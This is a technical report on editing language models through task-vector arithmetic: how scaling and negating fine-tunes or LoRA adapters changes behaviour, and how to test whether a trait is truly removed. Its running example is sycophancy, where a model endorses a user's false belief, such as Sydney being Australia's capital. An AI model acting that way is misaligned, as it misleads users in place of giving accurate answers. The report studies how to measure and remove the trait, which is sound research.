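# Scaling and Negating Behavioral Fine-Tunes: How Linear the Effect Is and Whether Traits Are Removed

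## What it means to scale or subtract a fine-tune

Scaling and negating a fine-tune are ways of editing a language model by doing arithmetic on its weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output. A developer first trains a model on a very large body of text, then often fine-tunes it by training it further on a smaller, chosen set of examples. Fine-tuning can give the model a skill, such as summarizing contracts, or a trait, a general tendency in its behavior such as agreeableness. It changes the existing weights slightly, and subtracting the old weights from the new ones gives the difference the training made. Anyone with both sets of weights can make that difference larger or smaller, then add it to the original weights or subtract it from them. Experiments are needed to find out whether the trait grows, shrinks and reverses in proportion, and whether subtraction removes the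 trait or only hides it.

The difference between the fine-tuned and original weights is usually called the task vector, a name Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022) introduced in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*. If θ₀ is the original weights and θ₁ is the fine-tuned weights, the task vector is τ = θ₁ − θ₀, subtracted weight by weight. The edited model has weights θ₀ + ατ, where α is called the coefficient. Setting α = 1 gives the fine-tuned model, and α = 0 gives the original. The edited model has the same size and shape as the original, so it takes no extra compute to run.

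Suppose one weight is 0.50 in the original model and 0.56 after fine-tuning, so its entry in τ is 0.06. An α of 0.5 puts the weight at 0.53, an α of 2 puts it at 0.62, and an α of −1 puts it at 0.44. The same α applies to every weight, so all the edited models lie on one straight line through the original and the fine-tune. The edit is an interpolation when α is between 0 and 1 and an extrapolation when α is above 1. When α is below 0, the edit is a negation, which also extrapolates, but past the original model and away from the fine-tune.

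The weights move in exact proportion to α by construction. The behavior need not, because a network passes its input through many nonlinear steps before anything comes out. (The tangent space, an approximation that a later section takes up, treats the output as if it did move in proportion.)

Some theory covers the models that lie between the original and its fine-tune. *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (Song and Zheng, 2026) describes linear mode connectivity, which two models have if the loss (the error that training reduces) never rises more than a small tolerance above that of the worse model anywhere on the straight line between them. Models with a shared starting point tend to have this property, since fine-tuning usually moves the weights only a short way. The survey also gives a bound for the midpoint: its loss exceeds the average loss of the two ends by at most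 (L/8) times the squared distance between them, where L limits how sharply the loss can curve. For an original model and its fine-tune, that distance is the length of τ, so a half-strength copy of a small fine-tune should be a working model.

This is reassuring about α = 0.5, but the definition covers only the line between the two endpoints, and amplifying a trait (α = 2) or subtracting it (α = −1) means going past them. The definition also concerns only loss, so the trait could still appear all at once along a path where the loss stays low.

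### Adapters and the sign rule

A task vector for a fully fine-tuned model is as large as the model itself. Many behavioral fine-tunes therefore use LoRA, a method that Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, introduced to make fine-tuning cheaper. LoRA freezes the original weights and learns a separate change for selected weight matrices. It builds that change from two thin matrices, B and A:

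W = W₀ + s·BA

If W₀ has d rows and k columns, B has d rows and r columns, and A has r rows and k columns. The rank, r, is small. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix and a rank of 16, storing the full change would take about 16.8 million numbers, while storing A and B takes 131,072. Hu and colleagues cut the stored file for one fine-tune of GPT-3, which has 175 billion weights, from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes. Training starts with random numbers in A and zeros in B, so the adapter changes nothing at first. After training, the product s·BA serves as a task vector for each matrix the adapter modifies.

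The built-in scale s causes some confusion because it is usually computed from a constant that is also called alpha. In the original method, s is this constant (lora_alpha in software) divided by the rank. Kalajdzievski (2023), in *A Rank Stabilization Scaling Factor for Fine-Tuning with LoRA*, argued that at high ranks this division shrinks the training signal so much that extra rank brings no benefit, and proposed dividing by the square root of the rank instead. With lora_alpha and the rank both at 16, the first convention gives s = 1 and the second gives s = 4. Training this adapter under one convention and loading it under the other runs it at a quarter or four times its proper strength, and every reported coefficient is off by that factor.

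Raising lora_alpha before training is also different from raising the coefficient afterwards. According to *The Hidden Power of Scaling Factor in LoRA Optimization* (2026), practitioners usually set lora_alpha to one or two times the rank, and larger values let training reach a lower loss than changing the learning rate can. The choice of lora_alpha therefore affects the learned values of B and A. The coefficient α multiplies the whole of s·BA after those values are fixed, so a coefficient of 1 leaves the adapter at its training scale.

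In code, it is tempting to apply a coefficient by multiplying every number in the adapter file by it. That works for a full task vector and fails for LoRA. Take an adapter of rank 1 with s = 1, in which B is the column (2, 1) and A is the row (3, −1):

| Edit | B | A | Rows of BA |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | (2, 1) | (3, −1) | (6, −2) and (3, −1) |
| Negate both factors | (−2, −1) | (−3, 1) | (6, −2) and (3, −1) |
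| Negate B only | (−2, −1) | (3, −1) | (−6, 2) and (−3, 1) |
| Double both factors | (4, 2) | (6, −2) | (24, −8) and (12, −4) |
| Double B only | (4, 2) | (3, −1) | (12, −4) and (6, −2) |

A coefficient c should multiply only one of the two factors, B or A, because (cB)(cA) = c²BA. Doubling both factors makes the weight change four times as large, and negating both leaves it the same. B and A affect the model only through their product, and a derivation in *Rethinking Adapter Placement* (2026) shows that the same is true of the training loss.

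Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Composing Parameter-Efficient Modules with Arithmetic Operations*, compared negating both of an adapter's factors, which is the wrong method, with negating only B. They trained an adapter for GPT-2 Large on toxic online comments, which raised the share of toxic text in its output from 5.8% to 34.3%. Negating both factors left the share at 34.3%, while negating only B reduced it to 0.1%. Their general rule is to negate the change a module makes, however the module is parameterized. In (IA)³, another parameter-efficient fine-tuning method, the parameters are multipliers that start at 1, so negating the change to a multiplier l gives 2 − l. Flipping the sign of l itself raised the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts ordinary text, from about 17 to 844 at full strength and into the billions at one tenth strength.

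The error is easy to make with standard tools. *Merging Adapters*, a guide to AdapterHub's library for combining adapters, describes a default method that multiplies both factors by the chosen weight, which scales their product by the weight squared. A researcher who used it to sweep a single adapter from −2 to 2, with the library's automatic normalization of weights switched off, would be applying coefficients from 4 down to 0 and back up to 4. A trait that responded in exact proportion to the coefficient would form a parabola when plotted against the weight, and "subtracting" the adapter would strengthen the trait. The library's option to negate only B fixes the sign, but a weight of −0.5 still gives a coefficient of −0.25. Another option multiplies the full product BA by the weight before splitting it into factors again, which gets both sign and size right as long as the new factors have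 enough rank. vLLM, a program for running models, avoids the problem when it applies the adapter's built-in scale s by multiplying only B by s.

### Three acts that share a name

People use "negation" and "subtracting a fine-tune" for three different operations, and evidence about one of them does not carry over to the others.

Subtracting τ from the model that acquired it gives θ₁ − τ = θ₀, the original model. Hu and colleagues suggest using this to switch a deployed model from one task to another, by subtracting BA and adding a different adapter's product. Apart from rounding, the restoration would be exact for any trait, so it is not evidence either way on whether subtraction removes traits. However, Hugging Face's *LoRA*, the guide to the company's adapter library, lists setup methods that alter the base weights before training begins, so removing the finished adapter from those weights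 does not by itself restore the original model. Hugging Face also warns in its reference pages that if training updated the model's bias terms (constants that a layer adds to its output), switching the adapter off will not reproduce the base model's output. Further training before the subtraction also means that the result is no longer θ₀.

Subtracting τ from the original model gives θ₀ − τ, which lies on the opposite side of the original from the fine-tune. In the one-weight example, the weight moves from 0.50 to 0.44, a value that no training run produced. If adding τ makes the model more toxic, subtracting it might remove some of the toxicity that the original model learned from its training text. Ilharco and colleagues tested this on GPT-2 and got fewer toxic outputs. The step size has to be tuned. Zhang and colleagues, for instance, used the largest coefficient that kept perplexity within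 0.5 of the original model's.

The practical case is usually harder than either. A developer has a model that is, say, too eager to agree with its users, and the habit came from a long training process with many other effects, so no task vector exists for the habit alone. The developer can train the habit into a copy of some earlier or related model, compute τ there, and subtract it from the model that has the problem. Mathematically, τ can be subtracted from any weights of the same architecture, but that doesn't guarantee the intended effect. Song and Zheng point out that the order of the units inside a layer is arbitrary, so in two independently trained networks the same position can serve unrelated functions. A common ancestor keeps the positions aligned, but subtraction can still work only to the extent that the two training processes produced similar behavior by changing the same weights,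 which a common ancestor does not ensure.

These last two cases can overlap. Zhang and colleagues started from Alpaca-LoRA, a model with an adapter for following instructions, trained it further on toxic replies, and subtracted the resulting change from Alpaca-LoRA itself. Geometrically, this extrapolates past the starting model. But they were using a change from their own training to reduce toxicity that the model had acquired in earlier training. I would count this as the easiest version of the practical problem, because τ was at least measured from the model it was meant to repair.

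### Sycophancy, and why researchers train it in

Sycophancy is the most important trait in the rest of this report. *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026), citing Sharma and colleagues, defines it as a model's tendency to prefer answers that match the user's beliefs over truthful ones. For example, a sycophantic model might agree with a user who says that the capital of Australia is Sydney. Training is a likely source. According to *It's Not Always Sycophancy* (2026), optimizing a model for helpfulness can inadvertently teach it to put helpfulness ahead of accuracy.

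*When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (2026) counts a response as sycophantic only if it meets three conditions: the user signals a belief, preference or self-image; the response moves toward it; and independent judgment suffers as a result. Warmth, politeness and sincere agreement do not qualify. This matters for subtraction because an edit that made a model curt could lower its score on a test that counts these as sycophancy, without improving its judgment. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) treats deference to the user as one case of revising answers when new information arrives, which models ought to do. Sycophancy on factual questions then means giving an unsupported assertion too much weight, and reducing the tendency too far could leave a model that ignores good corrections.

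Researchers who study the removal of such a trait often begin by strengthening it. They fine-tune a model on examples of the unwanted behavior, such as the toxic comments above, or on conversations in which the assistant endorses a user's mistakes. They do this partly because subtraction requires a τ, which is computed from the model before and after a fine-tune. The original model also serves as a reference. If the trait was weak before the fine-tune and strong after it, researchers can compare the edited model with one that never had the extra training, which is impossible for a habit of unknown origin.

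A task vector contains everything the fine-tuning changed, so one trained on toxic comments also carries the style and subject matter of online comments. It may also miss part of the trait. Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models*, found that a small set of attention heads, components that move information between positions in a text, carries a user's stated opinion into the model's answer. When the user gives no opinion and only asks "Are you sure?", a different set of heads suppresses the correct answer. A τ from a fine-tune on stated opinions alone might therefore have little effect on the model's tendency to back down when questioned.

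## What would count as linear, and what would count as removal

Doubling α doubles the change in every weight, but a claim such as "subtraction made the model half as sycophantic" is about behavior, where proportionality can be checked at three levels. The first is the model's logits, its raw outputs, which consist of one number for every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. The second is the log-odds that the model gives a trait-bearing answer, ln(p/(1 − p)) for a probability p, which is 0 at 50%, about 1.39 at 80% and about −1.39 at 20%. The third is the trait score that a judge, usually another language model, assigns to the text. A response can be linear at one of these levels and nonlinear at the next.

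### Outputs

For one prompt x and one logit f, a Taylor expansion around the original weights gives

f(x; θ₀ + ατ) = f(x; θ₀) + α(τ·∇f) + ½α²(τ·Hτ) + terms in α³ and higher

The gradient ∇f holds the logit's sensitivity to each weight. Multiplying each sensitivity by the matching entry of τ and adding the products gives the coefficient of α in the first-order term. A linear response would have no higher-order terms. The matrix of second derivatives, H, describes how the sensitivities change as the weights move, so the second-order term measures how much the response bends along τ. For a given prompt and task vector, both brackets are fixed numbers. Going from α = 1 to α = 0.1 therefore cuts the first-order term to a tenth and the second-order term to a hundredth, which is why any smooth response looks linear over small enough steps. The practical question is whether α = 1 or α = −1 is a small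 enough step.

Ortiz-Jimenez, Favero and Frossard (2023), in *Task Arithmetic in the Tangent Space*, tested this by deleting everything after the first-order term. They fine-tuned CLIP models, which match images to text, on eight image-classification tasks, then applied each task vector to the first-order approximation of the network. Accuracy fell well below that of the real fine-tunes, so for those models α = 1 was not small. (The next section returns to this work and to weight disentanglement, which keeps task vectors from interfering with one another and does not require their effects to be linear.)

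*Leveraging Submodule Linearity Enhances Task Arithmetic Performance in LLMs* (Dai, Hu and colleagues, 2025) uses a looser definition that needs no derivatives. A model counts as linear if its output at α lies a fraction α of the way along the straight line from the original model's output to the fine-tune's. Dai, Hu and colleagues measured departures from this in Llama-2 models fine-tuned for mathematics, coding and translation. The whole models scored poorly, but single layers, attention blocks and feed-forward blocks were almost perfectly linear when each was tested on a fixed input. This suggests that the nonlinearity comes mainly from stacking the components. The score only covers coefficients from 0 to 1, so it is not evidence about negation.

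A toy chain of layers shows how stacking does this. Suppose each of two layers multiplies its input by a number, and the edit changes those numbers from w₁ and w₂ to w₁ + αa and w₂ + αb. Each layer is exactly linear in α, but the chain multiplies its input by

w₁w₂ + α(aw₂ + bw₁) + α²ab

The last term appears because the second layer's changed weight acts on an input that the first layer's change has already altered. With L layers, the powers of α go up to α^L. If 32 layers each multiply by 1 and τ adds 1% to each multiplier, the chain multiplies by 1.37 at α = 1 and by 0.72 at α = −1, close to the first-order predictions of 1.32 and 0.68. If τ adds 10%, the true values are about 21 and 0.03, and the first-order predictions are 4.2 and −2.2. Real transformers add each layer's result to a running total instead of only multiplying, which weakens the effect, but cross terms arise in the same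 way.

Attention introduces higher powers of α even within one layer. An attention head computes how much one position draws on another by multiplying a "query" vector from the first by a "key" vector from the second. If the edit changes the weights that produce both vectors, their product is quadratic in α. The head then exponentiates these products and divides each exponential by their sum, which introduces every higher power of α. It uses the results to weight other vectors, which the edit may also have changed.

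Normalization layers rescale the network's internal state to a standard size, so they divide by a quantity that depends on α. If an edit adds αv to a state h, the rescaled sum turns toward v as α grows, and further increases in α change it less and less. *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau, 2026) derives this limit for activation steering, which adds a multiple of a fixed vector to the internal state while the model runs and leaves the weights unchanged. At very large coefficients, the logits settle at values that depend on v and its sign but not on the prompt. The proof does not cover a weight edit spread over many layers, though the effects of such an edit pass through the same normalization.

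### Log-odds

Even if the logits are exactly linear in α, the probabilities follow a curve. The model converts logits to probabilities with the softmax function, which makes the logarithm of the ratio between two tokens' probabilities equal to the difference between their logits. On a question with only "Yes" and "No" as answers, linear logits therefore give log-odds that are also linear in α. The probability of either answer follows an S-shaped curve that is steepest at 50% and nearly flat close to 0% and 100%.

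Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, give a reason to expect this of traits. They assume that the network represents a concept as a direction in its internal state and reads it with what is in effect a logistic classifier. Adding m copies of that direction then raises the concept's log-odds in proportion to m, whatever the prompt, so its probability follows an S-curve. In their terms, steering changes the model's prior belief in the concept, and examples in the prompt add evidence. They asked models whether they would say, for instance, a psychopathic statement, and found the S-curve within a limited range of m. Outside that range the theory is of little use, because the edited states no longer resemble any that the network normally produces.

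To handle answers longer than "Yes" or "No", Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Steering Works*, take two fixed answers to each prompt, one with the trait and one without, and subtract the model's loss on the first from its loss on the second. The difference is the log-odds of preferring the answer with the trait. They applied this measure to steering, LoRA and other weight edits, and again found that the log-odds changed linearly only at small coefficients (a later section covers the measured curves). But they edited only one layer of each model, so their results don't include cross terms between edited layers, which are an additional source of nonlinearity when a fine-tune changes every layer.

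Averaging over prompts can also make a curve nonlinear even when the model's response to each prompt is linear. Suppose a trait appears in 1% of answers to half the prompts and 39% of answers to the rest, for an average of 20%, and the edit shifts the log-odds on every prompt by exactly +2.77 at α = 1 and −2.77 at α = −1. The averages become 52.5% and 2.0%. Log-odds computed from these averages rise by 1.5 at α = 1 and fall by 2.5 at α = −1, although the two shifts are the same size on every prompt. Computing log-odds for each prompt before averaging avoids this problem if the model's probabilities are available.

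### The part that reverses and the part that does not

A response to α splits into two parts. Let r(α) be any measurement, such as a log-odds. Then

odd part = [r(α) − r(−α)] / 2

even part = [r(α) + r(−α)] / 2 − r(0)

The odd part contains the terms in α, α³ and so on, and reverses when α changes sign, while the even part contains the terms in α², α⁴ and so on, and stays the same. Adding the task vector changes the measurement by even plus odd, and subtracting it changes the measurement by even minus odd. The original model, one at +α and one at −α are enough to measure both parts. If the three measurements are independent and have the same standard error, the even part is about 1.7 times as uncertain as the odd part, because its calculation includes the original model's score at full weight. It is therefore worth measuring the original more carefully than the other two.

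If the even part is zero, the trait reverses exactly, but the effect may not be linear, since an effect proportional to α³ also reverses exactly. Testing for linearity requires a second coefficient size, such as 2α, where the odd part should be twice what it is at α.

The even part divided by the odd part measures lopsidedness independently of scale. *Direction-Flipped Influence Audits Reveal Hidden Structure in Moral Choices of LLMs* (2026) uses nearly the same ratio for prompts that push a model's moral choices in opposite directions. In its worked example, 60% of choices favor the young at baseline. One prompt raises that share to 80%, and the opposite prompt lowers it to 55%. In log-odds those changes are +0.98 and −0.20, so the odd part is 0.59, the even part is 0.39, and the ratio is about two thirds.

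Suppose a trait appears in 20% of a model's answers at α = 0 and in 80% at α = 1. The odds rise from 1:4 to 4:1, a factor of 16, or 2.77 in log-odds. If log-odds are linear in α, then α = −1 divides the original odds by 16, to 1:64, and the trait appears in 1.5% of answers. Addition raises the rate by 60 percentage points and subtraction lowers it by 18.5, so subtraction looks about a third as strong, even though the two shifts are equal in size in log-odds.

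Suppose instead that the change in log-odds is 1.77α + 1.00α². At α = 1 this also comes to 2.77, so the fine-tune behaves exactly as before. The other coefficients give different results:

| α | Trait rate if log-odds are linear | Trait rate with the α² term |
|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0.1% | 28% |
| −1 | 1.5% | 10% |
| −0.5 | 5.9% | 12% |
| 0 | 20% | 20% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 44% |
| 1 | 80% | 80% |
| 2 | 98.5% | 99.8% |

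With the α² term, subtraction reduces the trait to a minimum of about 10% near α = −0.89, and subtracting more makes the trait more common again. Past α = −1.77 it is more common than in the original model. A developer who subtracted more because some of the trait remained at α = −1 would therefore increase it.

A developer who has tested only the original model and the fine-tune cannot tell which column applies. Testing at α = 2 hardly helps, because both columns are close to 100% there. At α = 0.5 they differ by six points, and it takes around 260 answers for that gap to exceed two standard errors. At α = −1 the columns give 1.5% and 10%, which a much smaller sample can usually tell apart. Finding out how negation behaves therefore requires testing it directly. Xu and colleagues also allowed for the two directions to differ, by fitting a curve with separate decay parameters for positive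 and negative coefficients. In robot control, *Suppression Sticks, Locality Is Fragile* (2026) found that subtracting a task vector reduced success on its task to 0%, while adding the same vector left success at 50%.

There is good reason to expect some even effects. Taimeskhanov and colleagues show that in an idealized model that has learned its training data perfectly, steering raises the prediction error in proportion to α² near zero, with no linear term. Training has already minimized that error, so a small step in either direction increases it. General damage is therefore an even effect, at least for small α. If the original model had learned to suppress the trait, and damage weakened that suppression, the trait could increase in both directions, much as in the right-hand column. This mechanism is a conjecture, but the trait's α² term needs some cause of this kind.

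### Judged scores and their artefacts

Many studies of traits count sampled answers or ask a judge to score them, and both methods can make a linear effect look nonlinear. If a model shows a trait in 1.5% of its answers, a sample of a hundred will contain no cases of it more than a fifth of the time. Zero cases in a hundred is compatible with a true rate of 1.5% or 0.1%, and the log-odds of zero is minus infinity. Once the count reaches zero, further subtraction appears to do nothing, even if the model's preferences are still changing, which is a floor effect. There can also be a ceiling effect. When Bigelow and colleagues put many examples of a persona in the prompt, the model matched the persona nearly every time, which left steering little room to show an effect. Reading the model's token probabilities directly partly avoids these problems, because, as Taimeskhanov and colleagues point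 out, the probabilities can shift well before the change shows up in samples.

The judge's scoring can also put a ceiling on the measured effect. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) found that language-model judges bunched their ratings near the top of the scale, often giving the better answer in a pair more than 8 out of 10 and the worse one only slightly less. This varies by judge. In *Judging What We Cannot Solve* (2026), two Qwen models gave mathematical solutions scores close to 10, while two GPT-OSS models used most of the range. A trait that kept growing between α = 1 and α = 2 would seem to stop growing if the Qwen models were the judges.

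Compression can affect the other end of the scale too. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) compared judges with human graders on essays scored from 0 to 1,000. The judges averaged 62 points above the humans on the weakest fifth of essays and 216 below on the strongest fifth. Some judges were also consistently harsher than others. Subtracting the score at α = 0 removes constant harshness, as long as one judge scores everything, but it doesn't remove compression, which makes a steady trend appear to flatten at the ends. These audits concern essays and mathematics, so anyone using a judge for sycophancy would need to check it on answers whose degree of sycophancy is known.

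Broken text causes a worse problem, because gibberish contains no flattery and a judge may therefore give it a low sycophancy score. In *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, Bas and Novak (2025) steered Llama 3.1 8B toward 50 behaviors and found that the judged trait score rose with the coefficient, peaked and then fell, while coherence and relevance dropped throughout. The fall could mean that the trait weakened, or that the model had stopped writing answers in which a trait could appear. Weight edits carry the same risk. In *LARA* (2026), raising an adapter's coefficient from 1 to 3 increased perplexity from 1.71 to 219.

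Damage of this kind adds a negative even part to the trait score. It hides some of the growth at positive α and exaggerates the reduction at negative α, so subtraction looks more effective than it is. *LLM Persona Unlearning* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2026) reports an extreme case from an attempt to train rudeness out of a Llama model. Two standard methods scored about 74 and 75 out of 100 for forgetting, but only about 1 out of 100 for response quality. But *Between Suppression and Collapse* (2026), which tracked models as they unlearned political narratives, found that the narrative could fade before the quality of the text broke down. A sweep over α needs steps small enough to find any range where the trait has faded but the text is still intact.

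The usual remedy is to exclude incoherent answers. Li and colleagues exclude responses that the judge cannot assess, and score quality separately over all responses. This biases the trait score towards prompts the damaged model could still answer, so the share of excluded responses should be reported with it. Personality in weight space's *Behaviour*, a page from a project that adds trait directions to the weights of a small Qwen model, counts looping answers as damage before interpreting any effect. It also reports that 59% of responses hit the length limit mid-sentence. This truncation could be a serious problem for measuring sycophancy, since a reply that opens with praise may not reach its correction until the end.

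Xu and colleagues avoid generated text by measuring which answer a model prefers in fixed pairs. This measure can also mislead, because a model can strongly prefer the honest answer in a pair while being very unlikely to write either one. Xu and colleagues therefore track the pair's total probability as a separate measure of whether the model still works.

### Three tests of removal

Even if a trustworthy judge scores the trait at its floor in fluent text, subtraction may have removed what the fine-tune added, or it may only have kept it from showing in the output. *Position* (2026), a paper on how loosely researchers use the term "machine unlearning", criticizes evaluations that treat a missing answer as proof of forgetting. It argues that an edited model should count as having forgotten only if nobody can distinguish it from one trained without the data in question. For a trained-in trait,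 that comparison model is the original model.

*Hidden not Deleted* (2026) demonstrates one way a network can hide a feature without removing it. Many networks contain units that output zero whenever their input is below a threshold. In a small artificial network, a suppressed feature could sit just below such a threshold, still present but not visible in the output, and restoring a single number partly exposed it again. It is not yet known whether language models do this. If they do, it would also produce a floor inside the network, where further subtraction pushes the signal further below the threshold but has no visible effect.

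There is a reasonable case that a trait has been removed if the model passes three tests. The trait should be absent on new kinds of prompts, the model should give a proper answer in its place, and retraining on a small amount of trait data should not quickly bring the trait back.

Prompts that test for removal must differ from the training questions in more than wording. For sycophancy, a model edited with examples of users stating opinions should also be tested with users who ask "Are you sure?" Li and colleagues go further and instruct the edited model to adopt the unwanted persona, using instructions and questions that were not used in the edit. NPO, a common unlearning method, made the model much less able to reproduce its old rude answers, but the model remained rude, and its forgetting score rose only from 5.3 to 8.5 out of 100.

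Their definition of success requires the persona to stay below a set level under every instruction that requests it, which is stricter than removing a habit. A model that never had a sycophantic fine-tune can still play a flatterer when a novelist asks for one, and most developers would want to keep that ability. If a trait means a general tendency, comparing the edited model with the original on the same prompts seems fairer than requiring that the trait never appear.

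The absence of a trait also doesn't show what the model does instead. In *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors* (2026), some steering directions made a model stop asking the user for input without making it do anything else instead. A model that no longer agrees that Sydney is the capital of Australia should say that the capital is Canberra. Refusing, changing the subject or disputing whatever the user says would also lower its sycophancy score. Li and colleagues give each unwanted persona a desirable counterpart, which for sycophancy is honest and supportive, and measure how well the edited model expresses it when asked. A test for sycophancy should also include users who are right, because a model that has become contrarian will do well whenever the user is wrong.

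Kaleem (2026), in *Compared to What?*, found a similar overshoot with facts, and his experiment also shows most clearly why relearning matters. He taught two small language models the birth cities of invented people, then made them unlearn some of the cities. For comparison, he trained models that had never seen those people. He also built models that were certain to still store the facts, by freezing the lower layers during unlearning so that whatever those layers had stored stayed there. On ordinary and reworded questions, the models with frozen layers were almost indistinguishable from the ones that had never learned the facts.

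To tell them apart, Kaleem retrained each model on half of the forgotten people and tested it on the other half. One invented person's birthplace reveals nothing about another's, so a larger improvement on the second half than retraining on unfamiliar people produces suggests that some of the knowledge survived. The hiding models improved more than the never-taught ones, and so did models unlearned with NPO, even though probes (simple classifiers used to look for a fact in the network's internal state) found no more trace of the cities in the NPO models than in a never-taught model. The unlearned models also gave the right city a far lower probability than a never-taught model did. Part of that drop was general damage, which also affected people no model had been taught about, but the probability fell further for the forgotten people.

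Kaleem worked with facts and very small models. A relearning test for traits has to be different because traits, unlike birth cities, generalize from one example to another. A few dozen flattering replies can teach almost any model to flatter on new subjects, so improvement on unseen prompts does not show that the trait survived the edit. The test has to put the edited model and a model that never had the trait through the same retraining on the same data, and compare how quickly they learn it.

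The negated model could also take longer to reach a given trait rate simply because it starts lower. In the linear example, it starts at 1.5% and the original at 20%, so it must gain 2.77 more log-odds than the original to reach the same rate. Choosing a coefficient that gives both models the same initial trait rate removes this difference. Comparing the gain in log-odds per training step roughly corrects for it.

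How much a failed relearning test matters depends on who can change the weights. Anyone who has τ can add it back and undo the subtraction exactly, so the test is relevant only to people who don't have τ and must retrain. If a company serves a model through its own website and never trains it again, keeping the trait hidden on every kind of prompt may be enough. If it publishes the weights, or fine-tunes the model further on conversations in which users like being agreed with, the trait could return within a few training steps.

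## Fine-tuning in the tangent space

If a model's outputs had no terms beyond the first order in the weight change, its logits, at least, would change in exact proportion to the coefficient. Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues built and trained such a model from CLIP, after testing whether ordinary fine-tuning was already close to linear. Most of the evidence from their work and its successors concerns image classification, but it helps show what linearity would and would not do for negation.

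### Testing the linear explanation

Researchers had suggested that arithmetic on task vectors works because fine-tuning barely changes the weights, so the network stays in the region where its first-order approximation holds. That approximation, f_lin, keeps only the constant and first-order terms of the Taylor expansion in the previous section. The functions it can produce as τ varies make up the tangent space. Within that space, adding two task vectors adds their effects on every output, and subtracting one reverses its effect.

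In the first check, described earlier, ordinary task vectors lost accuracy when applied to the approximation. By a rough calculation from the published scores, average accuracy on the eight tasks fell from about 93% to 70% for the smallest image encoder, ViT-B/32, and from about 96% to 84% for the largest, ViT-L/14.

This did not yet refute the linear explanation, because the higher-order terms might help a fine-tuned model do its own task but have no effect when task vectors are combined. To test this, Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues added all eight task vectors to the original model, choosing the best coefficient separately for the real network and for the linear approximation. With ViT-L/14, the real network averaged 85.1% across the tasks and the approximation 75.2%. With ViT-B/32, the averages were 71.4% and 57.1%. Because the higher-order terms also contributed to the combined model, Ortiz-Jimenez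 and colleagues rejected the linear explanation.

The gap shrank as the models grew. The paper suggests this is because a larger model spreads the change over more weights, so each one moves less. Large language models might therefore be closer to linear than these image encoders, but that extrapolates across both model size and model type.

### Where a task vector acts

If linearity does not explain why task arithmetic works, something else must. Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues argue that the only necessary condition is weight disentanglement. Take several tasks, each with its own set of inputs, and suppose the sets do not overlap. The model is weight disentangled if, for any coefficients in the range of interest,

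f(x; θ₀ + α₁τ₁ + α₂τ₂ + …) = f(x; θ₀ + αₜτₜ) when x belongs to task t

and the output equals f(x; θ₀) when x belongs to none of the tasks. On a photograph of a car, only the coefficient of the car task vector matters. On a photograph of a sandwich, with no sandwich task in the set, none of them do.

The definition restricts which inputs a task vector affects, but not how the output on those inputs changes with αₜ. The response could be proportional, jump at some threshold, or turn back up at negative coefficients, as in the worked example with an α² term, and the model would still be perfectly disentangled. A successful merge of eight task vectors is therefore evidence that they don't interfere with one another, but it provides almost no evidence about whether half a task vector has half the effect. Disentanglement also doesn't imply that the edited model performs well on the tasks.

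They defined the disentanglement error, ξ(α₁, α₂), to measure departures from this ideal for a pair of tasks. It is the share of task 1 inputs whose predicted class changes when α₂τ₂ is added to a model that already has α₁τ₁, plus the corresponding share for task 2. If the digits vector changes 5% of the predictions about cars, and the cars vector changes 12% of the predictions about digits, ξ is 0.17.

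They computed this error on a grid of coefficients from −3 to 3. It was small near the original model and rose when both coefficients went above 1. The first-order approximation kept the error low over a wider area. Since the measure counts only changed predictions, a disturbance too weak to change the winning class counts as zero. That is reasonable for a classifier, but for a trait the measure would miss a steady drift in log-odds that had not yet changed the output.

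Disentanglement seems to come from pre-training. A ViT-B/32 fine-tuned from random weights reached an average accuracy of 48.5% on the individual tasks, so it could learn them to some extent. But adding the eight task vectors gave only 5.5%, compared with 5.3% for the untrained network.

### Training the first-order model

Applying an ordinary task vector to the approximation is a poor use of the approximation, because training chose those weights to suit a different function. Linearized fine-tuning trains f_lin itself:

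1. Keep a frozen copy of the original weights θ₀, and make a trainable copy θ that starts at the same values.
2. For each batch of inputs, compute the difference θ − θ₀.
3. Compute the original model's output, and the first-order change in that output along θ − θ₀.
4. Add the two, compare the sum with the correct answer, and adjust θ to reduce the error.

At the end, θ − θ₀ is the task vector.

Step 3 requires multiplying the Jacobian by the vector θ − θ₀. The Jacobian is the matrix of the outputs' gradients, with a row for each output and a column for each weight. It is far too large to store for every input, but forward-mode automatic differentiation computes the product without building the matrix. For each intermediate value in the network, it computes both the value and the rate at which that value would change if the weights moved along θ − θ₀. If a layer multiplies its input a by weights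 W, the value is Wa and the rate is (ΔW)a + Wȧ, where ΔW is the change in the weights and ȧ is the rate from the layer below. The rate does not include the product of ΔW and ȧ, which was the α²ab term in the previous section's toy chain of two layers.

The extra computation makes a linearized model take two to three times as long to run. Computing gradients for training takes about twice the usual time and memory. The model remains slower after training because the task vector suits the approximation rather than the real network, so the edited model has to stay in linearized form.

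There is a useful second description of what this training does. The neural tangent kernel compares two inputs by multiplying their gradients:

k(x, x′) = ∇f(x; θ₀)·∇f(x′; θ₀)

It is large when a change in the weights that moves the output on x would also move it on x′. Gradient descent on the linearized model moves the weights only along the gradients of the training examples, so the trained model has the form

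f_lin(x) = f(x; θ₀) + β₁k(x₁, x) + β₂k(x₂, x) + …

with one learned number β for each training example. A coefficient multiplies every β. Negation therefore turns each training example's influence into an equal influence in the opposite direction, and an input that has a kernel value of zero with every training example is unaffected at any coefficient.

Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues looked for this separation in CLIP by breaking the kernel into its eigenfunctions, the basic patterns that make up its predictions. After training on aerial photographs, the model used patterns that were much stronger on those photographs than on pictures of cars. The separation was far weaker in a randomly initialized CLIP model.

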